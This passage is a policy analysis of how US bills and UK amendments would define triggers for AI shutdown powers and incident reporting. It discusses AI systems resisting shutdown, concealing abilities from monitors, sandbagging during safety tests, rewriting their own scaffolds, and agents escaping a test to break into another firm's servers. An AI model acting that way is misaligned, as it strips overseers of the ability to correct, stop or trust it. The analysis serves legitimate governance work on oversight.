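| FRONTIER Act, proposed: emergency orders | Threatened effects: imminent catastrophic risk | Foreseeable harm to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion of damage, from listed conduct | No, but it must be foreseeable | Secretary of Commerce | Suspension or restriction |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, proposed | Process: AI used to build AI | Extent of use, including without human review | No | NIST decides what to request | Disclosure under a testing agreement |
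| Human Control Over AI Act, planned | Process and conduct | Recursive self-improvement, or changing its own objectives or controls | No | New federal agency | Ban until approved |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed | Capability | Human-level performance across many tasks, or the ability to disempower humanity | No | New federal agency | Ban, with prison for violations |

None of these texts defines learning as one of these events. California, New York and the FRONTIER Act mention "reinforcement learning" in their rules for adding up the computing power used on a model. The FRONTIER Act also uses the term in a provision that extends an emergency order to modified versions of the model named in the order. The EU's separate rules for high-risk products mention systems that keep learning after sale.

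A developer might still have to report some self-directed learning as an unauthorised change to a model's weights. The imaginary agent that trained itself in contract law overnight changed its own weights. The FRONTIER Act would arguably require its developer to report this within 72 hours, even if the agent had harmed nobody. California's law would require a report only if the change led to death or bodily injury. Neither provision would apply if the agent had gained the same ability by writing itself better notes and leaving its weights unchanged.

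The FRONTIER Act also has a provision that could cover an unsupervised capability gain. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess their safeguards at least every six months. If the assessor concluded that "emergent model capabilities" had invalidated an earlier finding of adequate safeguards, it would have seven days to report this to the government. The deadline would start only when the assessor reached that conclusion, so an ability that nobody tested for could go unreported.

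### What political leaders have asked for

On 21 September 2026, 22 leaders and ministers published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a joint appeal for human control of AI. The signatories included the leaders of Canada, Germany, Australia, Kenya and Singapore. Nobody from the United States, China or the United Kingdom was on the original list. The signatories want mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

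The call does not specify which capabilities or thresholds it means, and it does not mention self-improvement. These omissions make it easier for governments with different laws to sign, but leave them to do the difficult drafting. Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said that a UN summit in Barbados on 23 November had heeded the call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. The Finnish ministry's main takeaway from the summit, that AI should be human-centred and well governed, was also general.

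The Future of Life Institute welcomed the leaders' call, but its policy director, Brakel, went further in *We must pressure AI companies* (2026), urging governments to press companies to limit their use of recursive self-improvement immediately, until research has made it safe. Brakel also opposed any liability shield for AI companies and called for investment in ways to verify how AI hardware is used, which could support a future agreement between the US and China. A limit on recursive self-improvement would need a definition of the term, which the leaders' call avoids. Companies would need to know, for example, whether letting a model write training code already breaches the limit.

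In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, who sponsored the California, New York and Illinois laws, said AI was likely to advance faster than governments could currently act. They asked the laboratories to agree among themselves on a framework for pacing development that outsiders could verify, but said this should not replace government action.

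### The case for waiting

The best argument against legislating now is that there is no agreed way to measure what the laws would regulate. Khan makes this point about a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026, which would require companies to evaluate loss of control and track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. There is no accepted method for doing either. OpenAI proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, develop these methods with help from the companies. Khan warns that whoever defines the benchmark for self-improvement also defines what counts as dangerous. A law that looked neutral could then rest on standards shaped by the industry it regulates.

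Khan also points to the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which Congress passed in 2022. Four years later, officials still had not settled which incidents companies must report. "Critical safety incident" could be just as hard to define, and a loss of control is harder to recognise than a break-in to a computer network.

Khan's analysis came out before the text of the FRONTIER Act, but much of it applies to the bill. Outside assessors would have to judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, but methods for measuring several of those risks don't exist yet. The bill would also stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in areas such as incident reporting. Khan's main worry about OpenAI's plan is that Congress might override state laws before the federal replacement works.

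The FRONTIER Act could open such a gap. Its limits on state law have no delayed start date, but the government would have 180 days to set up a system for receiving incident reports, and developers would have at least a year to publish safety frameworks. The gap would be smaller if courts decided that the ban on "new" obligations did not apply to laws already in force, but the bill is unclear on this.

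These are good reasons to be careful with bans and with federal rules that displace state ones, but weaker reasons to delay reporting. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the state's approach as starting with structured transparency, to build the evidence needed for later regulation without freezing the technology. Incident reports are part of that evidence, and waiting for a perfect definition would mean going without them. The history of the cyber reporting law also suggests that waiting is not enough to produce a definition.

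A mistaken report also does much less harm than a mistaken ban. If a company reports a harmless incident, it loses some staff time and an official reads an unnecessary report. If a vague ban covers the wrong system, lawful research stops and somebody may go to prison. Reporting duties can therefore use broad definitions, while bans need narrow ones. American laws and bills often define reportable incidents narrowly and banned systems broadly. California and New York generally require a report of lost control only after an injury, while the proposed federal bans rely on terms such as "a broad range of domains".

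By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the legal definitions of a frontier model and of the developers that the law covers. The review does not include the definition of a critical safety incident.

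## What would let a government use emergency powers over AI?

Neither Parliament nor Congress has enacted a power designed to shut down an AI system. In an emergency today, ministers or federal officials would have to use laws written for floods, wars and sanctions. To see how far those laws reach, suppose that engineers are training a new model in a single data centre. They discover that it has rewritten the software controlling its own training and that it does not stop when they command it to. The company has not released the model, and the model has not harmed anyone.

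### Laws written for other emergencies

The UK's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or as war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to national security. The Act limits damage to human welfare to a fixed list of harms, including loss of life, damage to property, and disruption to energy, communications, transport or health services. The cause is irrelevant, so an AI system could create an emergency.

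Ministers can make emergency regulations if they are satisfied that an emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur. They must also be satisfied that the need is urgent and that existing law may not be enough. The regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can, including confiscating or destroying property, so ministers could use them to cut off a data centre's electricity.

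The regulations are subject to strong safeguards. They must be proportionate, cannot amend the Human Rights Act, and cannot create an offence punishable by more than three months in prison. They lapse seven days after ministers put them before Parliament unless both Houses approve them. Even with approval they lapse after 30 days, although ministers can make new ones. A court can also quash them.

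Emergency powers would be hard to use against the runaway training run because the model has not done any damage yet. Ministers would have to conclude that deaths or serious disruption were about to follow, which means predicting what an unfamiliar system would do next. The decision would be much easier if the system had started breaking into hospital networks, but by then it might be harder to stop. Governments have been reluctant to use the Act even in a clear emergency. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Parliament passed a new law instead.

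The US National Emergencies Act of 1976 lets the president declare an emergency and use powers in other statutes, which the president has to name. The Act itself does not define an emergency or give the president power to shut anything down. A declaration expires after a year unless the president renews it. Congress can end it sooner, but the president can veto that decision.

The best-known of those other statutes is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. It lets the president block or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The president can use it only against a threat that is "unusual and extraordinary" and comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. A president might use IEEPA against a Chinese company that was renting American chips for the runaway training run, but the act would not cover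 an American company training its own model in Texas.

In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs, even though it lets the president "regulate" imports. The president can still block transactions, because the statute expressly grants that power. But the ruling suggests that the Court would be sceptical if a president read a general word in an old emergency law broadly enough to cover an AI shutdown.

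The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put contracts needed for national defence ahead of other work, and allocate materials and facilities, even without a foreign threat or a declared emergency. The Act defines national defence to include protecting critical infrastructure. In 2023 President Biden issued an order that used the Act's information-gathering powers to make companies report large training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

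The Act might stop the runaway run indirectly, if the president required the data centre to give its chips to defence work. But Congress wrote the Act to get things produced, and a company could argue that the defence work was a pretext. A president could not safely rely on an unwritten emergency power either. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War, because no statute allowed it.

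### Export controls on Anthropic's models

In 2026 the US Commerce Department, without a kill switch law, used export controls to temporarily block access to new Anthropic models. Chi Onwurah, the MP who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, discussed one of them, Fable 5, in a Commons debate on 16 June, published in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Onwurah cited the recent American decision to withdraw foreign nationals' access to the model as an example of how a foreign government's decision could derail Britain's plans for digital public services.

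Export controls do not require an emergency. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends technology abroad or shares it with a foreign national inside the United States. The department does not have to show that a model has done anything wrong or that anyone has lost control of it.

But export controls govern who may have a technology, not whether its owner may run it. They could forbid the company in the test case from sending the weights to a foreign partner, but the run could continue in Texas with American engineers watching. They also bind only people and companies, so they would not stop a model from copying itself to a server overseas.

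### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act would create an emergency power designed for AI. Representative Ted Lieu introduced it as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. The text on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, so that version was not a response to the disclosure. The bill would give the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects American networks and infrastructure.

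The Act applies to AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, valued at market prices for cloud rental. A company is covered if it operates such a system, offers it to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue. CISA would update these definitions every year. Personal, academic and non-commercial use is exempt.

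The revenue test excludes small businesses, but it would also exclude a laboratory that had spent billions of dollars on a model and not yet sold anything. A runaway training run there could be as dangerous as one at OpenAI.

CISA would have to require covered companies to maintain the technical ability to stop a system's inference, end or suspend users' access, and shut the system down completely. This may be the most useful part of the bill, because a shutdown order achieves little if the company cannot carry it out. CISA would also consider requiring graduated responses to a credible risk of an incident, such as slowing a system down, reducing its computing power, disabling one of its abilities, or moving its work to an earlier version. In choosing among these responses, CISA would have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

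**What counts as an incident.** There are four kinds of "covered incident", and none of them counts if it happens during red-teaming or other structured testing:

1. Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
2. The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
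3. The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
4. A "loss-of-control scenario" occurs.

Only the second of the four requires harm. The damage threshold is $100 million, compared with the $1 billion California uses for catastrophic risk. A company must report any of the four within 15 days of becoming aware of it.

Under the bill, a loss-of-control scenario is one in which a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. The bill gives four examples: disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting such as critical infrastructure, changing safety restrictions without permission, subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. The definition does not require people to have lost the ability to stop the system, so disobedience could qualify even if the operator switched the system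 off within a minute.

Before using emergency powers, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and then determine that a covered incident "has occurred", so a prediction is not enough. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model because of what might happen next. Requiring a past event protects companies from orders based on speculation and gives a judge something definite to examine. It causes little delay when the event is an ignored shutdown command, but when the event is a disaster that kills ten people, the government can act only after the deaths.

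The bill does not specify how certain the Secretary must be that the incident occurred. It requires the response to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, so a minor breach should not lead to a full shutdown.

**What the company must do.** The company must carry out the order, preserve the weights and activity data, and notify users as far as practicable. Investigators may need the weights to find out what went wrong. CISA then checks compliance, visiting the site if necessary. The bill does not let officials shut the system down themselves, but the government could ask a court to intervene if the company refused.

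The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, which stays in force meanwhile. The request fails if the Secretary does not decide within five days. The company can also take the case to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The Secretary must report to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report. It also sets no expiry date for an order, so a shutdown could continue indefinitely unless the Secretary lifted it or a court overturned it.

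The maximum fine for defying an emergency order is $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other violations. The company must have a chance to be heard first. The smallest covered company earns about $1.4 million a day from its AI, so the maximum fine would be about 15 times its daily AI revenue. For a company that earned $50 billion a year from AI, the fine would be about 15% of daily AI revenue, and the company might decide to pay it while fighting the order in court.

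In the test case, the model's refusal to stop would probably count as the first kind of incident, and its changes to the training software could count as the fourth. The Secretary could then order a shutdown before anyone was hurt, if the company was large enough and the model had already used $100 million worth of computing power. A run that went wrong in its first week might not have used that much yet.

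### Britain's "last-resort" clause

British campaigners have tried to add a shutdown power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the rules protecting the computer networks of essential services. The Labour MP Alex Sobel and 11 other MPs from several parties proposed the power in new clause 12 (NC12). The campaign group ControlAI says in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* that it worked with Sobel on the clause.

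NC12 would not itself have created the power. It would have allowed the Secretary of State to make regulations that did so. The Secretary of State could then order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system that it made available, during an "AI security or operational emergency". According to the text published by Sobel, this requires reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- A relevant network, such as one used by an essential service, has suffered a security or operational compromise.
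- An AI system caused the compromise or contributed to it, whether or not the system was acting autonomously.
- The compromise poses a catastrophic risk, meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe and large-scale harm to human life.

"Reasonable grounds to believe" is a lower standard than having to establish that an incident has occurred, so a minister who acted on good evidence that later proved wrong would still have acted lawfully. The minister can also act before any harm occurs, but not in anticipation of a compromise. But NC12 requires a catastrophic risk, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act can apply to a system that hides one of its abilities.

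NC12 covers misuse of AI as well as AI that escapes human control. If a criminal gang used a model that followed its instructions to disable the power grid, the Secretary of State could order a shutdown. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the attack would not be a covered incident if the model did exactly what its operator intended.

The Secretary of State would have to report to Parliament within seven days of an order and try to arrange a debate in each House. Data centres would have to install the necessary equipment, hold regular emergency drills and complete a review before restarting. If the government suspected that an operator had broken these rules, it could close the premises or turn off the systems. The operator could then ask the High Court to cancel the government's requirements or award compensation. Because that right is attached to enforcement action, an operator might have to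 rely on ordinary judicial review to challenge the original shutdown order.

The amendment mentions "superintelligent AI" only in a duty to report to Parliament every six months on possible causes of emergencies. One listed cause is the development of systems that can compromise national security by themselves, escape human oversight and upend international stability, "including systems described as 'superintelligent AI'". No shutdown would depend on whether a system met that description. ControlAI's claim that the amendment defines superintelligence, possibly for the first time in law, therefore overstates what the clause does.

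NC12 did not become part of the Bill. The government had a comfortable majority when the Commons debated it on 16 June. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) reports that MPs rejected another amendment, on digital sovereignty, by 255 votes to 77.

### The second attempt, in the Lords

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed a revised version with Baroness Kidron and Baroness Harding. Its supporters called the power a "vital safety net", according to *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* (Fadilpašić, 2026). The revised text, listed among the amendments to the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (UK Parliament, 2026), keeps the same three conditions but makes two substantial changes.

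The first concerns unreleased models. Under NC12, the system that caused the compromise had to be available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to essential services, so a model still in training would not qualify. The Lords version also covers a system "operating from data centres", whether or not anyone outside the company can use it. The Secretary of State could shut down the data centre running an unreleased system, but could not order the system itself to be turned off, because that power is limited to systems deployed on a substantial scale.

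The Lords version also extends the duties to companies that deploy AI on a substantial scale. Under this version, failing to install the shutdown equipment or hold the drills could lead to two years in prison, whereas NC12 made this an offence without setting a sentence.

In the test case, the Lords clause might apply if the training run were in Britain, because a system that has taken over its own training software has arguably compromised the data centre's network. The Secretary of State would still need reasonable grounds to believe that this posed a catastrophic risk. That is a little easier than showing that an emergency is "about to occur" under the Civil Contingencies Act, but it requires much the same prediction.

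### The government's reply

The Cabinet Office said on 11 September that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off", according to *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack* (Lloyd, 2026). *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) quotes a blunter form of the objection, that the superintelligences would come from the United States.

The objection is right that the power is limited. A British minister could close a data centre in Slough while copies of the same model carried on running in Virginia. If hospitals depended on that data centre, closing it could also cause some of the harm the order was meant to prevent. But the amendment would still be useful if the dangerous system were running in Britain, or if cutting off British users would limit the damage. Sobel told MPs that having data centres in the UK allows the government to regulate them.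 The case for the power therefore depends on how often the important computers would be in Britain.

The government's opposition was enough to stop the clause in the Lords committee, because peers do not vote there and a single objection can block an amendment. A later list from UK Parliament begins at clause 37, so the committee had already passed the point where the shutdown power would have been added.

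The government's own amendments to the Bill, in the name of Baroness Lloyd of Effra, would let the Secretary of State order organisations that run essential services to stop using a supplier's product, or to disable it. The Secretary of State could do this only if the product's use poses or could pose a risk to national security, and the order is necessary and proportionate. The supplier can be anywhere in the world. The amendments do not mention AI, but they cover "goods, services or facilities", which is broad enough to include a chatbot or an agent.

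This could disconnect a dangerous American model from the British power grid, which a shutdown order to a British data centre might not do. The threshold is also much lower than in NC12, because a possible risk is enough and no network needs to have been compromised. But the order goes to the customer, so the model would keep running. The minister would usually have to consult the customer and the supplier first, unless that would harm national security, and give the customer a reasonable time to comply.

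In October the government went further on preparation and testing. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told MPs that officials were planning how to respond "when AI agents cause serious harm" and considering how the Bill could deal with loss of control (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). He also mentioned the reporting of near misses, which Baroness Harding had already proposed with a 72-hour deadline. His statement did not include a power to shut down AI systems.

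The government then tabled a new clause on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes its purpose as understanding how AI security incidents happen and preventing them from recurring, and says later regulations will set out the details. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes a much broader power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refuse. The power could apply to a foreign developer if a British energy company used its model.

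Smith objects that MPs and peers would have little time to examine the clause, and that Britain depends on foreign models. Smith cites GovAI research that found companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK, compared with the US. This is a reasonable argument against rules that every release must satisfy, but a weaker one against an emergency power that ministers might never use. A company could still be reluctant to build data centres in a country where the government could close them.

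### Which powers could stop the run?

The table applies each power to the runaway training run, with the data centre assumed to be in the UK for the British powers and in the US for the American ones.

| Power | What officials must establish | Could it stop the run? |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Contingencies Act, in force | Serious damage is threatened, the need is urgent and existing law may not be enough | Yes, if they can show that an emergency is about to occur |
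| IEEPA, in force | An extraordinary threat, largely from abroad | Only if the threat and an interest in the property are foreign |
| Defense Production Act | National defence needs the facilities | Perhaps, by giving the chips to other work |
| Export controls, in force | The technology needs a licence | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act, proposed | A covered incident has occurred | Probably, at a large company that sells AI |
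| NC12, not adopted | Reasonable grounds to believe that a deployed AI system has helped to compromise a network, with catastrophic risk | No, because the model is unreleased |
| Clement-Jones clause, opposed by the government | The same, but the system need only be operating from a data centre | Possibly, by closing the data centre |
| UK orders to customers, proposed | A possible risk to national security from a supplier's product | No, but essential services could be told not to use the model |

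### Is self-directed learning a trigger?

Self-directed learning is not a trigger for emergency powers in any of these laws, bills and amendments, including the AI Kill Switch Act and NC12. A system could choose its own goals, data and tests, and become far more capable, without meeting any of NC12's conditions.

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, self-directed learning could still be evidence of an incident, depending on the system's conduct. If the imaginary agent that taught itself contract law had been told only to sort invoices, learning law might count as pursuing a goal that nobody intended. The Act would also apply if the agent hid its new ability from a monitoring system. But if the agent hid nothing and its developer failed to notice, the gain in ability would not be an incident in itself, however large it was.

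Another amendment to the British Bill comes closest to a trigger based on self-improvement. Baroness Kidron proposed it with Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Harding. It sets out "red lines" for AI products that the Bill would regulate as digital services. One of them is "autonomously self-replicating, self-improving, or acquiring compute or other resources", but only to the extent that this puts the integrity of data at risk. The AI Security Institute would have to assess and approve each product before anyone could offer it in the UK.

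This is a condition for entering the market, so it would not give ministers a power they could use in an emergency. It would also come too late for the runaway training run, because a company applies for approval when it wants to release a model. A separate proposal by Clement-Jones comes closer to an emergency power. It would let the Institute set safety standards for the most advanced systems, inspect them, and suspend those that failed, if their capabilities posed a material risk to essential services. Self-improvement could be one of those capabilities, but the Institute would have to write a standard for it first.

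## Why is a legal trigger so hard to define?

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) could become law within weeks. It is still in the House Homeland Security Committee, but its sponsor, Ted Lieu, wants Congress to pass it before he joins the House Democratic leadership in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The British clause, NC12, did not become part of its Bill, but peers reused the clause's three conditions in their own version. Six cases show what each text would cover.

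1. An AI company's current model writes nearly all of the code and training data for its successor. Managers study the test results and approve the release.
2. An agent told to fix a billing program also rewrites its own scaffold, unasked, so that it remembers more from one job to the next.
3. An agent that maintains hospital computers keeps notes on the faults it finds. After a year, the notes would let it break into most hospital networks, though it has not tried.
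4. Months after a model's release, a researcher discovers a prompt that gets it to find serious flaws in the software that runs power grids.
5. During a hacking test, an unreleased model gets out of its test environment and breaks into another company's servers, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.
6. A company orders its AI to take over all of its research without human review, and gets the far more capable model that it wanted.

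We assume that each company is large enough for the American bill to apply. For NC12, we also assume that the data centre is in Britain and that ministers have already made the regulations the clause allows.

| Case | AI Kill Switch Act | NC12 |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes its successor and people approve it | No, because the company intended it | No, because no network is compromised |
| Agent upgrades its own scaffold | Possibly, as an unintended goal or an unauthorised change to its rules | No, because there is no catastrophic risk |
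| Agent learns to break into hospitals | No, unless it hides the skill or uses it | No, until it breaks in |
| Ability discovered months after training | No, unless the model hid it from a monitoring system outside a test | No, until the model helps to compromise a network |
| Model escapes from a test | Disputed, because of the exemption for testing | No, because the model is not available to the public or essential services |
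| Company automates all its research | No, because the company intended it | No, because no network is compromised |

Neither text clearly covers any of the six cases, though not every gap is a mistake. When managers approve a successor that AI has written, they can still reject it or switch it off, so there is no emergency. The hospital agent is more worrying because it could do great damage before anyone had the power to stop it.

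### Proving what a machine was trying to do

The American bill defines loss of control as a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. That definition excludes self-improvement that a company asked for, even if the results are dangerous. In the automated laboratory, the staff might soon understand too little of the research to correct it. Under some wider definitions, that would be a loss of control, but the bill would not apply until the system did something the company didn't want.

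The definition also favors companies that give agents vague instructions. If a company tells an agent to improve the next model by whatever means work, very little the agent does will count as pursuing an unintended goal. A company that gives narrow, careful instructions is more likely to have an incident to report.

Unintended goals are also hard to prove. The billing agent might have upgraded its memory as an end in itself, which nobody intended, or because it expected a better memory to help it fix the program. In the second case, it had the intended goal but chose an unexpected method. The changed files would look the same either way. An official could read the agent's written reasoning, but such reasoning doesn't always reliably show why a model acted.

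An early news report and the later investigation gave different accounts of the goal of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The difference might not have mattered under the bill, because OpenAI had intended neither goal. But it took outside experts with privileged access to establish the goal, and an official acting in an emergency would have had only hours to do so.

The bill's examples of loss of control are easier to prove because they describe conduct that logs can record, such as changing a safety restriction without permission. But the bill lists them as examples of a system pursuing an unintended goal, so a company could argue that the government has to prove the goal as well as the conduct.

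Another difficulty is that Lieu takes the bill's definition of AI from a 2020 statute, which describes machines that can work towards "human-defined objectives". The phrase is an awkward fit for a power aimed at systems whose objectives no human chose. It probably would not defeat an order, because a system that *can* follow human objectives meets the definition even when it doesn't follow them. But the mismatch illustrates a warning in *Defining Technologies of our Time*, a handbook for legislators, which found that drafters often copy definitions from earlier laws without noticing the assumptions that come with them (Cavello, Garcia and Tursman, 2026).

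### Waiting for damage

NC12 avoids the problem of intention because it applies whether or not the system acted autonomously. But it applies only after a network has been compromised. The minister could know everything about the hospital agent and still have no power over it until it broke in, when it might need only minutes to do the damage.

One part of the American bill requires at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. Officials would struggle to apply those figures quickly. Adding up the cost of a cyberattack can take months. Deaths are easier to count but may be hard to attribute to the attack. If patients die while a hospital's computers are down, investigators have to work out which of them would have died anyway.

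PauseAI UK also criticises waiting for harm because small incidents can be early signs of large ones. British rules for reporting cyber incidents consider factors such as the number of users affected, the length of the disruption and the size of the area it covered. Suppose an AI system fails in a completely new way at a small water company and the staff fix it within an hour. The failure looks minor under those rules, so nobody warns the larger companies that use the same model. The group wanted the rules to take account of any type of AI failure new to the sector, even if staff had prevented the damage.

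The alternative is to act on what a model can do. The US Commerce Department did roughly this in June, when it restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic, quoted in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the government had learned that Amazon researchers could get past Fable 5's safeguards and use the model to find and exploit security flaws. The case closely resembles that of the power-grid software. Officials could act before any harm occurred because export controls don't require an incident.

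However, a model's abilities alone are a poor reason for an emergency shutdown. Engineers who protect a power grid also want a model that can find flaws in the grid's software, so that they can fix them. The danger depends on who can use the model and whether the flaws have been fixed, neither of which is a property of the model itself.

### Naming the process

Lawmakers could instead name the process they fear, such as AI that improves itself, but ordinary machine learning also fits most descriptions of self-improvement. A US defence statute of 2018 defines AI partly as any system that can "learn from experience and improve performance when exposed to data sets". In an analysis included by Cavello and colleagues, Mark Dalton finds this definition broad enough to cover nearly any intelligent system. That breadth suited the statute's purpose, which was to help the Department of Defense plan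 and budget for AI, but a shutdown law with the same wording would also cover a spam filter.

A narrower definition might cover only self-improvement without human approval. The billing agent would qualify, and so would any agent that saves useful notes without asking, which many do every day. The company whose model wrote its own successor would not qualify, because managers approved the release. But the definition would treat managers who studied the new model for a month the same as managers who approved it in five minutes. The automated laboratory could avoid the definition by adding one employee to approve everything.

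A definition of the process would also do little to identify dangerous systems. The billing agent's better memory is probably harmless, but an ordinary training run that people supervised throughout could produce a system able to find flaws in power-grid software.

### The case for technology-neutral law

In early 2026, the British government chose to leave AI out of the definition. On 5 February, a Commons committee considered amendments, based on PauseAI UK's proposals, that would have made the involvement of "autonomous or adaptive systems based on machine learning" relevant to whether and how companies report a cyber incident. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, opposed them. He described the Bill as "technology-agnostic" and said it named no other risk factors for reporting, so naming this one would put "an undue priority on one category or source of risk", according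 to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026). The MP who had moved the amendment withdrew it, so the committee did not vote.

Cavello and colleagues provide good evidence for Narayan's approach by comparing two kinds of legal definition. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, defined AI by what it can do, and had to update its definition after ChatGPT and similar systems appeared. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, an American bill first proposed in 2019, covers automated systems that make important decisions about people, whatever technology they use, and its definition needed no update.

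A neutral law can also be quicker to use. Under NC12, a minister needs reasonable grounds to believe that AI caused or contributed to the compromise of a network. If hackers have disabled a hospital, it may take days to discover whether they used AI, and patients are in the same danger either way.

But neutral rules usually depend on effects, so they also apply too late. They treat an AI system like any other faulty product, even though an AI system could copy itself to other computers or hide from engineers trying to switch it off. If the people in charge have to act before they lose control of a system, the law has to describe warning signs that are specific to AI.

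The government has since moved partly towards this view. In October, Narayan told MPs to prepare for serious incidents in which AI agents "behave unexpectedly or act beyond their instructions". Technology-neutral wording describes harm to a hospital or a power grid well, but it is much less useful for detecting a system that has escaped control without yet harming anything.

### When a test goes wrong

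The American bill's definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Some exemption is necessary because testers deliberately try to make models resist shutdown or deceive their monitors, and a company that had to tell Homeland Security every time they succeeded might run fewer tests.

Lieu's bill may not cover the July attack that prompted it. He introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. According to Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, Lieu called the bill a response to the problem of a model that had "gone rogue and escaped its guardrails". But OpenAI said that the incident "occurred during an internal evaluation", and Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill exempts structured testing.

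It is unclear whether the exemption would apply. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. The government could argue that Hugging Face's servers were not part of a controlled environment, so the exemption ended when the agents reached them. OpenAI could reply that "other structured testing" is a separate category that does not require a controlled environment. The agents attacked Hugging Face to get better scores in the test, so OpenAI could also argue that the test was still running.

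The government's argument seems better, because the exemption would otherwise protect a company most when its test was most out of control. But a court would not have to accept the government's interpretation. American judges used to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, until the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright* in 2024. Cavello and colleagues argue that legislators now have to get definitions right themselves.

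The exemption also weakens the rule against concealment. Under the bill, a system that hides an ability from a monitoring mechanism has caused an incident. The incentive to hide an ability is strongest during a safety test, when a model can do badly on purpose, but concealment during structured testing would not count. If the model in the power-grid case had hidden its skill during testing before release, its developer might not have to report the concealment even after the researcher's discovery.

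### Models that outsiders cannot use

Companies do their AI research with their newest models, often before selling them. A law that covers only products on the market will therefore miss much of the work that could lead to recursive self-improvement. NC12 is limited to such products, so it would not cover the automated laboratory even if the laboratory's model attacked a hospital.

The American bill is less clear. A covered company must meet tests of computing cost and revenue and also offer "such technology" to others. Broadband Breakfast takes this to mean that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties. That would exclude a new research model, which has no customers or revenue.

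But the text also supports a broader interpretation, in which the sales and revenue conditions determine which companies are covered but not which systems. An incident could then involve any of a covered company's systems that met the computing-cost test. OpenAI would be covered because it sells ChatGPT, and an order could apply to a model it had never released. Under this interpretation, the bill would reach most of the leading companies' internal work, though it would still exclude a laboratory that sells nothing.

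Homeland Security could settle this itself. The bill requires it to update the definitions of covered companies and covered technology within 90 days and then every year, and courts generally respect powers that Congress expressly gives an agency. The bill gives the department no power to redefine which security incidents count, although Roll Call reports that the department would decide this. Only Congress could change the exemption for testing or the reference to unintended goals.

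### How much can change before a report arrives?

The American bill gives companies 15 days to report an incident. At the doubling time of 3.6 months that METR estimated in November 2026, or roughly 110 days, the time horizon of leading models grows over t days by a factor of:

2^(t/110)

If the time horizon doubles every 110 days, it grows by about 10% in 15 days (2^(15/110) ≈ 1.10). If progress were ten times as fast, the time horizon would double every 11 days and grow about 2.6-fold in 15 days (2^(15/11) ≈ 2.6). The table applies the same calculation to other deadlines.

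| Period | Growth at the current pace | Growth at ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours, the deadline for reports in New York's law and the FRONTIER Act | 2% | 21% |
| 7 days, the longest wait for the government to reconsider a shutdown order | 5% | 55% |
| 15 days, the American bill's deadline for reports | 10% | 2.6-fold |
| 60 days, the time limit for challenging an order in court | 46% | More than 40-fold |

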